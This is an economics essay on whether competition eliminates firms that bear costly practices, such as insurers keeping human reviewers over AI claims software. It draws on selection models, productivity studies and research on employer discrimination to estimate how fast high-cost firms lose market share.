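If firms depend on outside investors, their survival depends on which investors keep their money. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that an investor whose investment rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share ends up with all the wealth. This investor need not be the most rational, since a rational person may prefer a different balance of risk and return.

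Later work gives Friedman more support. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, showed that investors with wrong beliefs lose their wealth to those with correct ones if all are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible event. Real investors can't trade all such claims, so those with wrong beliefs may survive. For example, if optimists push up the price of an asset, better-informed investors may spend more and save less, and end up with a smaller share of the wealth.

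In one of Blume and Easley's 2002 examples, an investor always puts an eighth of his wealth into a technology that yields a fifth less than an available alternative. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were well informed. Unless the second investor starts with more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth, the mistaken investor and the inferior technology both keep a large share indefinitely. Investors who overrate human reviewers could likewise keep paying for them.

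### Rivals that gain by hurting each other

The models so far treat each firm as too small to affect the price by itself. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) considers firms with market power. Such a firm can become more likely to outlast its rivals by giving up some profit in a way that costs them more.

Suppose two insurers share a market, and the profit on each policy is 120 minus the total number of policies they sell, in thousands. If each sells 40,000, each makes 40 per policy, or 1.6 million, and neither could earn more by changing only its own sales. If one then sells 50,000, the profit per policy falls to 30, so that insurer makes 1.5 million and its rival makes 1.2 million. It loses 100,000, while its rival loses 400,000. If investors or imitators compare the two, the insurer that expanded looks like the better firm.

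If the rival copies it, both sell 50,000 and make 20 a policy. Another round takes them both to 60,000, where profit is zero. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that imitation among identical firms leads to this competitive outcome, even if no firm maximizes its profit. This is bad for human control, because large firms keep up the margin that pays for reviewers by holding back their sales.

A control cost makes the firms unequal, though, and Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) prove in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that Vega-Redondo's result fails with even the slightest difference in costs. But in their experiments, the competitive outcome still predicted people's behaviour well. *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, a study of evolving decision rules in markets with few firms, shows that selection can instead favour cooperation. Firms that match their rivals and restrict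 output together earn the highest joint profit, and if enough of them exist, they tend to take over. Prices then stay high enough for some costly practices to last.

### When the longest survivors are mainly lucky

Stronger selection doesn't always leave better firms. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates fifty firms, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A firm's performance is its skill, worth 1 or 0, plus luck. In every period the worst-performing tenth close and new firms, half of them skilled, replace them.

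If luck changes every period, the skilled share keeps rising. But if each firm draws its luck once, at its founding, from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, the skilled share rises at first and later falls back towards half. Initial luck might be an exclusive contract or a founder's connections.

As selection continues, the standard for survival rises, which can lower the share of skilled firms among the survivors. In Denrell and colleagues' example, when a firm needs a performance above 2 to survive, skill helps a great deal, and about 63 per cent of survivors are skilled. When it needs more than 20, nearly all survivors are extraordinarily lucky, one extra point of skill hardly matters, and only 51 per cent are skilled. If luck instead follows a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare, the skilled share keeps rising, from 87 per cent of firms that perform above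 2 to 94 per cent of those above 3. But if luck builds up from year to year, selection eventually lowers the skilled share, provided it removes enough firms each period.

Average performance improves throughout, so the industry looks healthier even while the useful practice becomes rarer. If human control saves money, it corresponds to skill in this model, and lasting luck can reverse its early gains. Lasting luck instead protects firms with reviewers if human control costs money, because going without it is then the skill. In both cases the share of firms with human control drifts back towards its share among new firms, so founders' choices can matter more than which old firms close. This also weakens Manne and Zywicki's inference that a practice found in long-lived firms probably helps them.

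Selection can also remove a good practice before it has time to work. Denrell and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Denrell and James March, in which a technology that starts badly and improves with use tends to disappear, even if it would eventually have outperformed the alternatives. In an industry where firms fail quickly, this could happen to an audit team that needs three years to learn where claims software goes wrong, or to unsupervised software that makes expensive mistakes at first.

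### Which versions of the as-if argument survive

Friedman's version fails as a general rule but holds under narrower conditions. If firms sell much the same product, grow mainly out of profits, reinvest similar shares of their revenue and face only modest risks, then a firm that maximizes profit will eventually displace one that pays for control that brings no offsetting benefit. Two ordinary insurers nearly meet these conditions, though their risks may not be modest.

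Alchian's milder version holds in more settings, but only if "better than its rivals" means that a firm grows faster over a run of good and bad years. By that measure, an insurer can offset the cost of human control by having patient owners or by avoiding the worst losses.

Enke claimed that economists can treat an industry as if every firm maximized profit. This may hold for prices even when it doesn't describe how the firms behave, because imitators who undercut one another can bring the price down to cost.

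Most of these theorems describe what happens after unlimited time. A manager deciding whether to keep reviewers needs to know whether a cost of 5 per cent matters within ten years. That depends on how fast high-cost firms shrink or close.

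## How much firms' costs differ and how fast high-cost firms shrink or close

Costs differ widely among firms in the same industry, though they would nearly match if competition removed high-cost firms quickly. Syverson found that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity made, on average, 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. If the two pay the same prices for inputs, the less productive plant spends almost twice as much per unit.

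That is an average, and in some industries the ratio is well above 2. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios of more than 5. In Britain, Dosi and colleagues found that output per worker was more than three times as high in a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average as in a firm one standard deviation below it.

Economists usually state such gaps as differences in natural logarithms, so that equal gaps mean equal ratios. A ratio of 1.92 is a log gap of 0.65. A log gap of 0.05 is a difference of about 5 per cent, and a log gap of 0.30 is a difference of 35 per cent.

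The insurer with reviewers has a cost of 100, and its rival has a cost of 95. This is a log gap of 0.05, about a thirteenth of the gap between strong and weak US plants. If insurers differed in efficiency as much as those plants do, and their efficiency followed a bell curve, hiring the reviewers would move an average insurer from the 50th percentile of efficiency to about the 42nd. Controls that created a log gap of 0.30 would move it to the 12th. The six-person audit team, which costs 0.06 per policy, would make no visible difference.

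A control cost of 5 per cent is therefore unlikely to decide most firms' survival, though it could put a firm that was already near the bottom out of business. Nobody knows how well the comparison fits insurers. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) measures productivity across almost the whole US private economy but leaves out finance, insurance and real estate because their output is hard to measure.

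### Measurement errors and advantages that fade

Part of the apparent efficiency gap between plants comes from measurement error. Syverson lists many ways to mismeasure inputs, such as counting employees instead of hours or valuing machines at book value instead of by what they contribute. If a plant's workers are better trained than the records show, the plant looks more efficient than it is. Measuring output by revenue instead of physical quantity makes the gap look smaller. Efficient plants tend to charge less, so their revenue understates how much more they produce.

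Random errors in measured TFP make the gaps between plants look wider and selection look weaker than they are. If half of the measured variance in TFP were error, the true ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles would be about 1.6, and a researcher who compared plants' growth with their measured TFP would find only half the true strength of selection. Nobody has established how large the errors are. Some economists suspect that worsening survey data explain why the gaps between US plants seem to have grown since the 1980s, but Decker and colleagues found growing gaps in administrative records as well.

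Productivity advantages also fade. A US plant typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its TFP advantage from one year to the next, according to the studies Syverson surveys. At that rate, a plant that leads its industry by 20 per cent will lead by only 2 to 7 per cent five years later. (Measurement errors exaggerate the fading, because an error in one year's data is seldom repeated in the next.) The cost of human control lasts longer than most of these advantages, because an insurer that has people approve every claim pays for it every year. Selection therefore has longer to act on this cost than on most of the differences that economists have studied.

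### Efficient firms earn more but hardly grow faster

A low-cost firm can take over a market by earning more and using the money to expand. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) tested these two steps separately in *Corporate performances and market selection*. They followed Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees from about 1990 to 2004, and compared firms only with others in the same narrow industry, such as footwear or machine tools. They measured efficiency as value added per worker, which is revenue minus the cost of purchased materials and services, divided by the number of employees.

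More efficient firms had higher profit margins. Differences in efficiency explained about as much of the variation in margins as all the lasting characteristics of individual firms combined. But firms with higher margins hardly grew faster. Margins explained about 5 per cent of the variation in sales growth in most industries, and efficiency typically explained less. Averaging over four or five years did not reveal a stronger link. In about half of the industries, the link between efficiency and growth was then too weak to distinguish from zero.

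If insurance works the same way, the insurer with reviewers would earn less than its rival every year but keep most of its customers. It would be like Becker's firm, which spends part of its potential profit on something else. The Italian and French evidence is also a problem for Nelson and Winter's model, in which profitable firms invest what they earn, because these firms had the money to expand and, for whatever reason, mostly did not use it that way.

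Cost differences can matter in the long run even if they explain little of the variation in firms' growth. A firm's yearly sales growth also depends on won contracts, fires, strikes and fashions, and commonly has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points or more. If cost differences typically added or subtracted 2 points, they would explain only 1 per cent of the variance. Yet a firm that gained 2 points a year for 30 years would end up 1.8 times as large as it would have been otherwise. Judging how long human control could last therefore requires knowing the size of the effect, not just the share of the variance it explains.

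### Most productivity growth happens inside firms

Dosi and colleagues studied 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They began by splitting each industry's productivity growth into two parts, with the same bookkeeping that separates the causes of a fall in human control:

ΔΠ = Σ s̄·Δπ + Σ π̄·Δs

Here Π is the industry's productivity, π is a firm's productivity, s is the firm's share of the industry's employment, and a bar marks the average of two successive years. The first sum is the within-firm part, which comes from changes in firms' own productivity. The second is the between-firm part, which comes from workers moving to firms that are already more productive.

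In the median industry, the between-firm part was 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and minus 1 per cent in Germany. A negative figure means that employment moved towards less productive firms. Market selection was no more visible in the two countries with a reputation for fierce competition. It was not tied to particular industries either. In textiles, the between-firm part was 57 per cent in France and negative in the other three countries.

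These figures can be low even when selection is strong. Suppose two firms with equal employment produce 100 and 120 per worker. A year later both have improved by 4, and the better firm's share of employment has risen from 50 to 52 per cent. The industry's average has risen from 110 to 114.4. Of that gain of 4.4, 4 comes from improvement within the firms and 0.4 from the movement of employment between them, so the between-firm part is 9 per cent, as in the median US industry. The better firm has grown 8 per cent relative to its rival, on an advantage of about 20 per cent (a log gap of 0.18), which gives a selection strength of more than 0.4. The between-firm part is a small share of the gain only because both firms improved so fast themselves.

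The split does show where change came from. If firms give up human control in the way they have raised their productivity, most of the decline in control will come from firms that change their practices. However, Dosi and colleagues could not count the contribution of closures and new firms, which is a large gap, because the data do not distinguish a firm that closed from one that stopped filing accounts.

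### An advantage helped only in the year it appeared

Dosi and colleagues related each firm's sales growth to its productivity, measured as output per worker, in the same year and in the year before. In the median industry of every country, the coefficient was about 0.2 for productivity in the same year and about minus 0.2 for productivity in the year before.

Suppose an insurer dismisses its reviewers and permanently raises its output per worker by 10 per cent. In the first year, its sales grow 2 percentage points faster. In each later year, the higher output per worker again adds 2 points to growth, but the previous year's higher output per worker subtracts 2 points. So the insurer becomes 2 per cent larger and then grows at the same rate as its rivals. In the replicator equation, it would instead pull further ahead every year.

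Productivity explained between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation in growth, almost entirely through changes in productivity rather than its level. Using total factor productivity instead of output per worker gave similar results.

Even in the first year, part of the effect may come from sales growth raising measured productivity. If a firm wins a big order but doesn't hire until the following year, its sales and output per worker both rise in the first year, even though it hasn't cut any costs. When it hires the next year, output per worker drops back and sales growth returns to normal. Dosi and colleagues found that past growth did not lead to higher productivity, but their check cannot rule out an effect within a single year.

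They suggest that levels may also seem not to matter because a comparison of all car makers mixes firms that sell to different customers. The maker of a small Fiat, for example, does not compete with Ferrari. A lower-cost producer of small cars might outgrow other producers of small cars, but this would not show in the statistics. If that is right, the estimates understate how strong selection would be between two insurers that sell the same household policy. The estimates would apply better to insurers if customers came to treat a policy with human review as a different product.

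Lasting advantages show a small effect over longer periods. When Dosi and colleagues compared four-year averages, the positive coefficient was usually a little larger than the negative one. Adding the two gives a selection strength of about 0.035 in the median French industry and 0.047 in the median British one. At those values, a firm with 10 per cent higher output per worker would grow by an extra third to half of a percentage point a year.

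### How much likelier a weak plant is to close

US Census Bureau records show closures more clearly because they cover individual plants. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024) used these records in *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level* to compare manufacturing plants in the 1980s and the 2000s. They use "profitability" to mean the revenue a plant gets from given inputs. A plant whose profitability was 10 per cent below another's was about 0.8 percentage points more likely to close in the following year in the 1980s, and 0.6 points more likely in the 2000s.

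Those differences are modest compared with the overall closure rate, which was 10 per cent a year in the 1980s and 8.3 per cent in the 2000s. At the 2000s rates, 42 of 100 average plants would still be open after ten years. That number would fall to 41 if a control cost lowered profitability by 5 per cent for all ten years, and to 35 with a log gap of 0.30. Even a very expensive form of human control would thus account for only a small part of the closures. A company may also close a plant but continue operating elsewhere under the same sign-off rules.

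Whether a plant closes depends on demand for its products as well as its costs. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied US makers of nearly uniform products such as ready-mixed concrete and cardboard boxes. The census records physical quantities for these plants, so they could separate a plant's efficiency from the price it charged. Plants were more likely to survive if they were more efficient or if demand for their products was stronger, and demand mattered more.

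Customer loyalty helps plants survive, as does efficiency, so human control could last wherever customers want it. An insurer known for settling disputes fairly, for example, could outlast a cheaper rival. Studies that rely on revenue cannot separate efficiency from loyalty, so they underestimate how much each helps a plant survive.

### The pressure on weak US plants has fallen

Decker and colleagues calculated TFP for about two million yearly observations of US manufacturing plants between 1981 and 2010 and compared it with each plant's employment growth over the following year, counting a closure as the loss of all its jobs. The table shows how much faster, in percentage points a year, employment grew at a plant with TFP one standard deviation above its industry's average than at a plant with average TFP. The selection strength, in brackets, is this difference divided by the standard deviation,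 which was about 0.4.

| Plants owned by | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young high-tech firms | 13 (0.33) | 16 (0.40) | 9 (0.23) |
| Older high-tech firms | 6 (0.15) | 5 (0.13) | 3 (0.08) |
| Other young firms | 10 (0.27) | 9 (0.24) | 6 (0.16) |
| Other older firms | 5 (0.14) | 5 (0.14) | 5 (0.13) |

In high-tech manufacturing, selection acted two to three times as strongly on young firms (those less than five years old) as on older ones. Elsewhere it was about twice as strong for young firms at first, but only slightly stronger by the 2000s. If AI firms without human control are mostly young, those that save money will expand faster than established companies do, and those whose software makes ruinous mistakes will close faster. An old insurer with reviewers would face less of this pressure, though it could still lose customers to the newcomers that succeed.

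In high-tech manufacturing, firms' response to productivity roughly halved between the 1990s and the 2000s. The general decline in the movement of jobs between US firms could have occurred because firms had become more alike, which left less reason for jobs to move, or because differences between firms had come to matter less. The gaps between firms had grown, so Decker and colleagues concluded that the response had weakened, and they kept that conclusion in the final article (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020).

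The most likely cause is that hiring and firing became more expensive. Cooper and colleagues built a model of a plant's employment decisions and used it to test four explanations: a change in how profitability fluctuates, greater impatience among owners, more market power and higher costs of adjusting employment. Only higher adjustment costs could produce most of the decline. This result depends on the model's assumption that labour is the only input that is costly to adjust. However, investment in equipment also became less responsive among high-tech plants of young firms, so these firms had not simply switched from hiring workers to buying machines.

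The OECD attributes much of Canada's slower productivity growth between firms to fewer workers moving to more productive employers. Older workers change jobs less often, and the OECD estimates that this effect of an ageing workforce could explain about 10 per cent of the decline in Canada's productivity growth between 2002–2007 and 2014–2019.

A strong firm can grow only as fast as it can hire, as the Canadian finding illustrates. A weak firm may therefore last for years because its staff stay, even when its rivals could pay them more. This would protect it less against a rival that needs few staff. For example, an insurer that uses software to pay claims doesn't have to hire the reviewers of the insurer it replaces.

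### What happens when a new technology arrives

The averages above come mostly from ordinary times, when no single practice divided an industry. A new technology often brings a different sequence, which Michael Gort and Steven Klepper described in 1982. Many new firms enter with different ideas about how to use it. Only some of these ideas work, so the gaps in productivity between firms widen. In the shakeout that follows, the successful firms expand and many of the others close, which narrows the gaps again and raises the industry's average productivity. Decker and colleagues cite evidence that US high-tech industries went through something like this in the 1990s.

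During the first phase, selection looks weak because efficient and inefficient firms still exist side by side. If insurers with and without human reviewers are both prospering a few years after capable software arrives, the cost of human control may still matter, because an industry about to go through a shakeout could look the same. Bottazzi and colleagues note that about half of new firms close within five years in the countries with data, so the failure of a few start-ups without human control would prove little.

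In American retail, a more productive kind of firm did take over. Between 1977 and 2007, retailers with a single shop fell from half of the market to a third, almost entirely because large national chains expanded. The chains were about 35 per cent more productive, according to the research that Decker and colleagues summarize. Even with that advantage, they took 30 years to go from doing as much business as single-shop retailers to doing twice as much. That implies a selection strength of about 0.08, close to the lowest figure in the table of manufacturing plants. At the same pace, single-shop retailers would take about 190 years to fall from 90 per cent of a market to 10 per cent.

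Steel changed faster. Minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces, while the older integrated mills first make iron from ore in blast furnaces. Electric furnaces made roughly a tenth of American steel in the early 1960s and about half four decades later. At that pace, going from a tenth of the market to nine tenths would take about 80 years. Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker, in *Reallocation and Technology* (2015), studied US steel plants from 1963 to 2002 and found that the shift of output to minimills produced about a third of the industry's productivity growth. Competition from minimills also drove out weak integrated mills, and the productivity of those that remained rose sharply.

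The minimills started with simple products such as reinforcing bars and for decades could not make good sheet steel, so integrated mills survived longest in the products that minimills could not yet make. Human control might disappear in the same uneven way, first from small, routine insurance claims and much later from disputed ones. The comparison is limited, though, because an integrated mill cannot become a minimill without building a new plant, whereas an insurer can drop its reviewers and keep everything else. Human review could therefore vanish from insurance much faster than blast furnaces vanished from steel, with the same insurers still in business.

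### How many years displacement would take

We can use selection strength to estimate how many years high-cost firms take to lose market share. Suppose that firms with human control hold 90 per cent of a market, that the other firms have lower costs, and that no firm changes its practice. The two groups' growth rates then differ by k × c a year, where k is selection strength (the β of the replicator equation) and c is the log cost gap.

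At the start, the firms with human control do nine times as much business as the others. When they are down to 10 per cent of the market, they do a ninth as much. The ratio has to shrink by a factor of 81, whose natural logarithm is 4.39, so the number of years is

t = 4.39 / (k × c)

With a k of 0.2, displacement takes 439 years if the control cost is 0.05 and 73 years if it is 0.30. At the lower control cost, the firms with human control would lose one percentage point of the market in the first ten years.

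If the gap starts at zero and widens by 0.10 a year, perhaps because the software keeps improving, the cumulative difference in growth rises with the square of time. The formula becomes t = √(2 × 4.39 / (0.10 × k)), which gives 21 years when k is 0.2.

| k | Basis for the figure | Years if c = 0.05 | Years if c = 0.30 | Years if the gap widens by 0.10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | US retail, 1977–2007; plants of older high-tech firms, 2000s | 1,099 | 183 | 33 |
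| 0.2 | Near the middle of the US plant estimates | 439 | 73 | 21 |
| 0.4 | Plants of young high-tech firms, 1990s | 220 | 37 | 15 |
| 1 | Hypothetical | 88 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | The example built on Winter's model | 29 | 5 | 5 |

The most defensible value for an ordinary industry is around 0.2, which lies within the range of the US plant estimates. Those estimates measure total factor productivity (TFP), so a 5 per cent difference in cost counts as a 5 per cent difference in productivity.

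The much lower estimates from France and Britain, 0.035 and 0.047, refer to output per worker, which a control cost lowers by a larger percentage than it raises total cost. Suppose wages make up 25 of the cheaper insurer's cost of 95. Adding 5 for reviewers raises the wage bill by a fifth, so output per worker falls by about 17 per cent, while total cost rises by only about 5 per cent. On that assumption, the French and British figures correspond to k values of about 0.12 and 0.17. The first-year effect in the same study is also 0.2, but this is a coincidence. That effect does not recur, so it cannot be used as a yearly selection strength.

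### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

The strongest reason to expect a higher k is that control cost lasts, so firms without it keep their advantage. Owners hesitate to build new branches on an advantage they expect to fade. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an advantage of which 70 per cent remains each year is worth about three times its first year's profit. A permanent one is worth 21 times its first year's profit, or seven times as much. If investment rose in proportion, a k of 0.2 would become 1.4, and displacement would take 63 years at a control cost of 0.05 and about 10 years at 0.30.

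Some evidence weighs against such a large correction. Bottazzi and colleagues report that differences in output per worker among the Italian and French firms hardly faded from year to year. The firms' growth still barely responded to those differences, although general productivity growth may make them look more lasting than they were. So a lasting advantage does not guarantee a strong response, though random errors in the data alone could have hidden as much as half of the true effect.

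Other considerations point to a lower k. The US estimates compare plants of the same size. A plant with a permanent advantage may grow only until it reaches the size that suits it, whereas under the formula it would keep growing faster than its rivals forever. The estimates also describe employment, which can change differently from sales. And they come from factories, most of which sell to other businesses that compare prices closely. A cheaper insurer would gain less from households that renew their policies without comparing prices.

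With a 5 per cent control cost, none of these adjustments shortens displacement by selection alone to a decade. That would require a k of almost 9, over twenty times the highest estimate for US plants. With a 35 per cent control cost (a cost gap of 0.30), it would require a k of about 1.5, only slightly more than the correction for lasting advantages could produce. The speed of displacement therefore depends far more on whether human control costs 5 per cent or 35 per cent than on any refinement of the estimates.

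The case of the widening gap looks the most alarming, but it also needs the most caution. After 21 years, firms with human control would have costs eight times as high as their rivals'. By the formula, they would still hold 85 per cent of the market after six and a half years, when their costs were already almost double, which is hardly believable if customers can choose. The replicator equation does not account for firms running out of money, and economists have estimated k from the much smaller gaps between firms that were still in business. If AI cut the costs of uncontrolled firms by 10 per cent every year, the survival of firms with human control would depend on how far prices fell with those costs and on whether anyone was willing to cover their losses.

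## Whether competition drives out employers who discriminate

Most firms with high costs would cut them if they could, but an owner who keeps people in charge on principle chooses to pay extra. Economists have long studied another costly preference, that of employers who pay more to avoid hiring women or black workers. Prejudice harms the people it excludes, while human control may protect people, but both preferences lower the owner's profit.

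Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treats prejudice as a price that an employer puts on contact with a group. Suppose a workshop needs ten workers, men and women do the job equally well, and the weekly wage is 100 for a man and 80 for a woman. An employer who minds hiring a woman as much as losing 10 a week acts as if she cost 90, and hires women. One who minds it as much as losing 30 acts as if she cost 110, and hires men. If the workshop takes in 1,100 a week after paying for materials, the employer who hires women makes a weekly profit of 300, and the one who hires men makes 100.

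If workshops that hire women then expand and takings fall by 15 per cent, to 935, the employer of women still makes 135 but the employer of men loses 65. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that only the least discriminatory firms survive in the long run.

*Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 1998) argues that others have glossed over the conditions Becker attached to this result. An unprejudiced employer must be able to enter the industry and grow without rising unit costs. If nobody can enter, an unprejudiced buyer may still purchase the firm and change whom it hires. Becker also did not expect competition to end discrimination completely. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* gives the example of customers who pay higher prices to avoid dealing with black employees. An employer who accommodates them loses nothing, just as an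 insurer loses nothing by keeping reviewers its customers are willing to pay for.

### Owners who accept lower profit

An owner may care about both profit and human control. Let v be the amount per policy that the owner would give up to have people approve claims, and c the control cost. The owner wants to keep the reviewers as long as v is greater than c, but the firm may not be able to afford them.

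Suppose each policy ties up 50 of capital, on which investors expect 6 per cent, or 3 per policy. Competition has pushed the price down to 98, so an insurer without reviewers, whose costs are 95, earns exactly 3. An owner who spends 2 per policy on human control still earns 1 and can carry on indefinitely. An owner who spends 5 loses 2 per policy and has to find the money elsewhere. So even in a fully competitive market, an owner without outside investors can give up the whole ordinary return on capital for something he or she values. An audit team costing 0.06 per policy would use only 2 per cent of that return.

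A buyer who didn't care about human control could earn the full 3, and might offer to buy the firm. Whether the owner should accept depends on the kind of preference he has. An owner who dislikes employing women only avoids displeasure by hiring men, and selling the firm would avoid it too, so he does better to sell and live on the proceeds. An owner who enjoys employing relatives, or is proud that people decide every claim, would lose that enjoyment or pride by selling. Economists call this second kind of preference nepotism or favouritism.

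*A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market* (2016) extends Becker's model to cover both discrimination and favouritism, and concludes that in the long run market forces drive out firms that practise the first but not the second. Hellerstein and colleagues cite Becker's remark that favouritism would survive the buying and selling of firms, but add that competition for customers may still end it. In the insurance example, the outcome depends on the size of the cost, since the owner can bear 2 but not 5. Companies with thousands of shareholders have less protection from market pressure, because few of those shareholders take pride in how the company settles claims.

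### Banks under new competition

American banks are a good test because regulation long protected many of them from competitors. Ashenfelter and Hannan (1986), in *Sex Discrimination and Product Market Competition*, found that banks employed a smaller share of women where a few banks dominated the local market. But their data covered only New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and concentrated markets may differ from others in ways unrelated to prejudice.

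In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) studied a change in competition instead. In the early 1970s only twelve states let banks open branches freely within their borders, and the others lifted their restrictions at various dates over the next 25 years. They compared bank workers' wages with other wages in the same state, before and after deregulation, and compared the change with that in states that had not yet deregulated. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent and women's by 3 per cent. If a man had earned 100 and a woman 70, they would now earn 88 and 68, so her pay would rise from 70 to 77 per cent of his even though she earned less than before.

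Black (1999) reports in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* that women's share of managers' jobs also rose by about 4 percentage points. Banking's share of state employment did not fall significantly, which counts against the idea that banks simply needed fewer workers.

The results fit Becker's theory, but men's pay can fall for other reasons. Bidner and Sand (2016) point out that when deregulation lowers wages in trucking, men who work in shops lose a good alternative but women mostly don't. This weakens men's bargaining position even if no employer becomes less prejudiced. The wage data also track workers rather than banks, so they don't show whether prejudiced banks lost business or kept it and changed whom they promoted. The same distinction matters for human control, which could decline because firms that use it lose business (selection) or because those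 firms stop using it (a change of practice).

Foreign competition had a smaller effect. Black and Elizabeth Brainerd compared US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1994. Rising imports narrowed the unexplained wage gap between men and women more in industries that a few firms had dominated than in industries that were already competitive. Black puts the average effect at 0.034 log points, about a quarter of the total narrowing over the period. But trade also lowered women's relative wages in other ways, and overall it widened the gap.

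New firms may have mattered more than competitive pressure on existing ones. In *Racial Discrimination and Competition*, Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein found that bank deregulation also reduced the unexplained wage gap between black and white workers outside banking by making it easier to start firms.

### Higher profit without faster growth

Hellerstein and colleagues matched census records of workers to 3,089 US manufacturing plants. If women's lower wages only reflected lower productivity, plants with more women would earn no more than others. But among the quarter of plants with the largest shares of their industry's output, a plant with 10 percentage points more women had a profit rate about 1.6 points higher, before deducting the cost of capital. Plants with smaller shares showed no clear link. Becker's theory predicts this pattern if only firms with market power can give up profit to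 discriminate.

The theory also predicts that the more profitable plants will grow faster, or that unprejudiced owners will buy the others. Hellerstein and colleagues found no significant sign of either between 1990 and 1995, and their published article (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske 2002) kept that conclusion.

The finding is weaker evidence against selection than it looks. At a selection strength of 0.2, a cost advantage of 1.6 per cent would add about 1.6 per cent to a plant's sales over five years. In the comparison within the narrowest industries, the margin of error ran from about 5 per cent slower growth to 4 per cent faster. The study could therefore rule out selection stronger than roughly 0.5, but had little chance of detecting selection at the speed that other US plant data suggest. A five-year study of insurers with and without reviewers would have the same limitation, unless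 it covered a very large number of insurers or human control cost a great deal.

### Whether discriminating employers closed sooner

In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2010) followed 29,935 Austrian firms that started between 1978 and 2003. They took a low share of women relative to the industry average as a sign of prejudice. The quarter of firms with the lowest relative shares closed at a rate about a fifth higher than that of firms in the middle. Firms with the highest relative shares lasted no longer than those in the middle. The final version is Weber and Zulehner (2014).

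Weber and Zulehner calculate that this means closing 18 months earlier, but they base the figure on a median observed life of 6.25 years, and nearly half of the firms were still open when the data ended. The closure rates are a better guide. About 26 per cent of the firms closed over an average of 8.7 years of observation, or roughly 3 per cent a year. At that rate, 74 of 100 start-ups would still be open after ten years. If the rate were a fifth higher, 69 would still be open.

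A start-up may employ few women by chance rather than because of prejudice, since the average firm in the study had only 11 employees. The link was stronger among firms with at least ten employees, where chance matters less, which supports Weber and Zulehner's reading. But their data didn't include profits or working hours, and they concede that a manager who discriminates may be bad at other things too.

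Surviving firms that began with very few women hired more of them over their first five years. Weber and Zulehner see this as learning, but some of the increase would have happened anyway, because a small firm that starts with few women by chance will tend to move back towards the average.

*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager 2016) measured discrimination more directly. In 2004 Pager and her colleagues sent matched teams of a white, a Latino and a black man, with equivalent invented résumés, to apply for jobs at 170 New York businesses. Employers called back or offered jobs to 31 per cent of the white applicants, 25 per cent of the Latinos and 15 per cent of the black applicants. Pager later traced 139 of the employers in a business directory. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36 per cent of the 33 that had discriminated against the black applicant had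 gone out of business, compared with 17 per cent of the other 106.

Those percentages represent 12 closures among the 33 employers that discriminated and 18 among the rest. If the 33 had closed at the same rate as the rest, there would have been about six closures among them, so the finding depends on about six extra closures. Adjusting for an employer's size, sales and industry barely changed the result. Pager suggests that employers who hire on a "gut feeling" may also make poor decisions about investment and finance.

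The size of the effects supports that suggestion. Comparable Austrian women earned about 12 per cent less than men in 2003–2005. A start-up with 30 percentage points fewer women than usual would pay about 4 per cent more in wages, or 2 per cent more in total if wages were half its costs. Among US plants in the 2000s, a 2 per cent cost disadvantage raised the yearly closure rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The difference in closure rates was about 0.6 points in the Austrian study and about 4 points in Pager's. Small young firms may be much more sensitive to costs than factories are, but other weaknesses probably account for much of the difference. If so, neither study shows how soon a control cost of the same size would close an otherwise well-run firm.

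### When the costly preference is a moral one

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) applied Becker's reasoning to conduct that most people admire. He treated ethical behaviour as a normal good, meaning something people buy less of when their income falls. If some firms cut costs by employing children, prices fall, which reduces the profits of owners who refuse to do the same. Those owners must employ children too or close. In a less extreme case, they become less willing to give up income for their principles.

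That milder case matters for human control because it takes effect before a firm loses money. The insurer that could earn 8 per policy without reviewers gives up 5 to have them, which leaves 3. If the price falls by 2, its profit with full review falls to 1. The owner could still afford full review, but might have people read only the largest claims, at a cost of 2, and keep 4. Human control would then decline without any firm failing or losing a customer.

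Shleifer's discussion of corruption shows that competition spreads bribery only when it saves firms money. If a firm pays a bribe to avoid a larger tax bill, its costs fall, and its competitors have to pay bribes too. Competition doesn't spread bribes for permits to which firms are already entitled, because those bribes raise costs. Likewise, competition pushes firms to drop human control only where doing so saves money.

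Shleifer doubted the obvious remedies. Customers may come to reject goods made by children, but in the short run they want cheaper goods. Persuasion works better on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, than on subcontractors with none, and he expected governments with weak enforcement to fail against the pressure to cut costs. Even so, he thought competition might improve ethical behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. That long-run effect does little to help a firm deciding now whether to keep its reviewers.

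In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) challenge the claim that competition erodes ethics. They consider suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions and might reason that "if I don't do it, someone else will". In their model, intense competition does not crowd out this kind of ethics among profitable suppliers. Competition makes it more likely that a customer refused by one supplier will go to another, but it also lowers the profit on each customer, so suppliers gain less by relaxing their standards.

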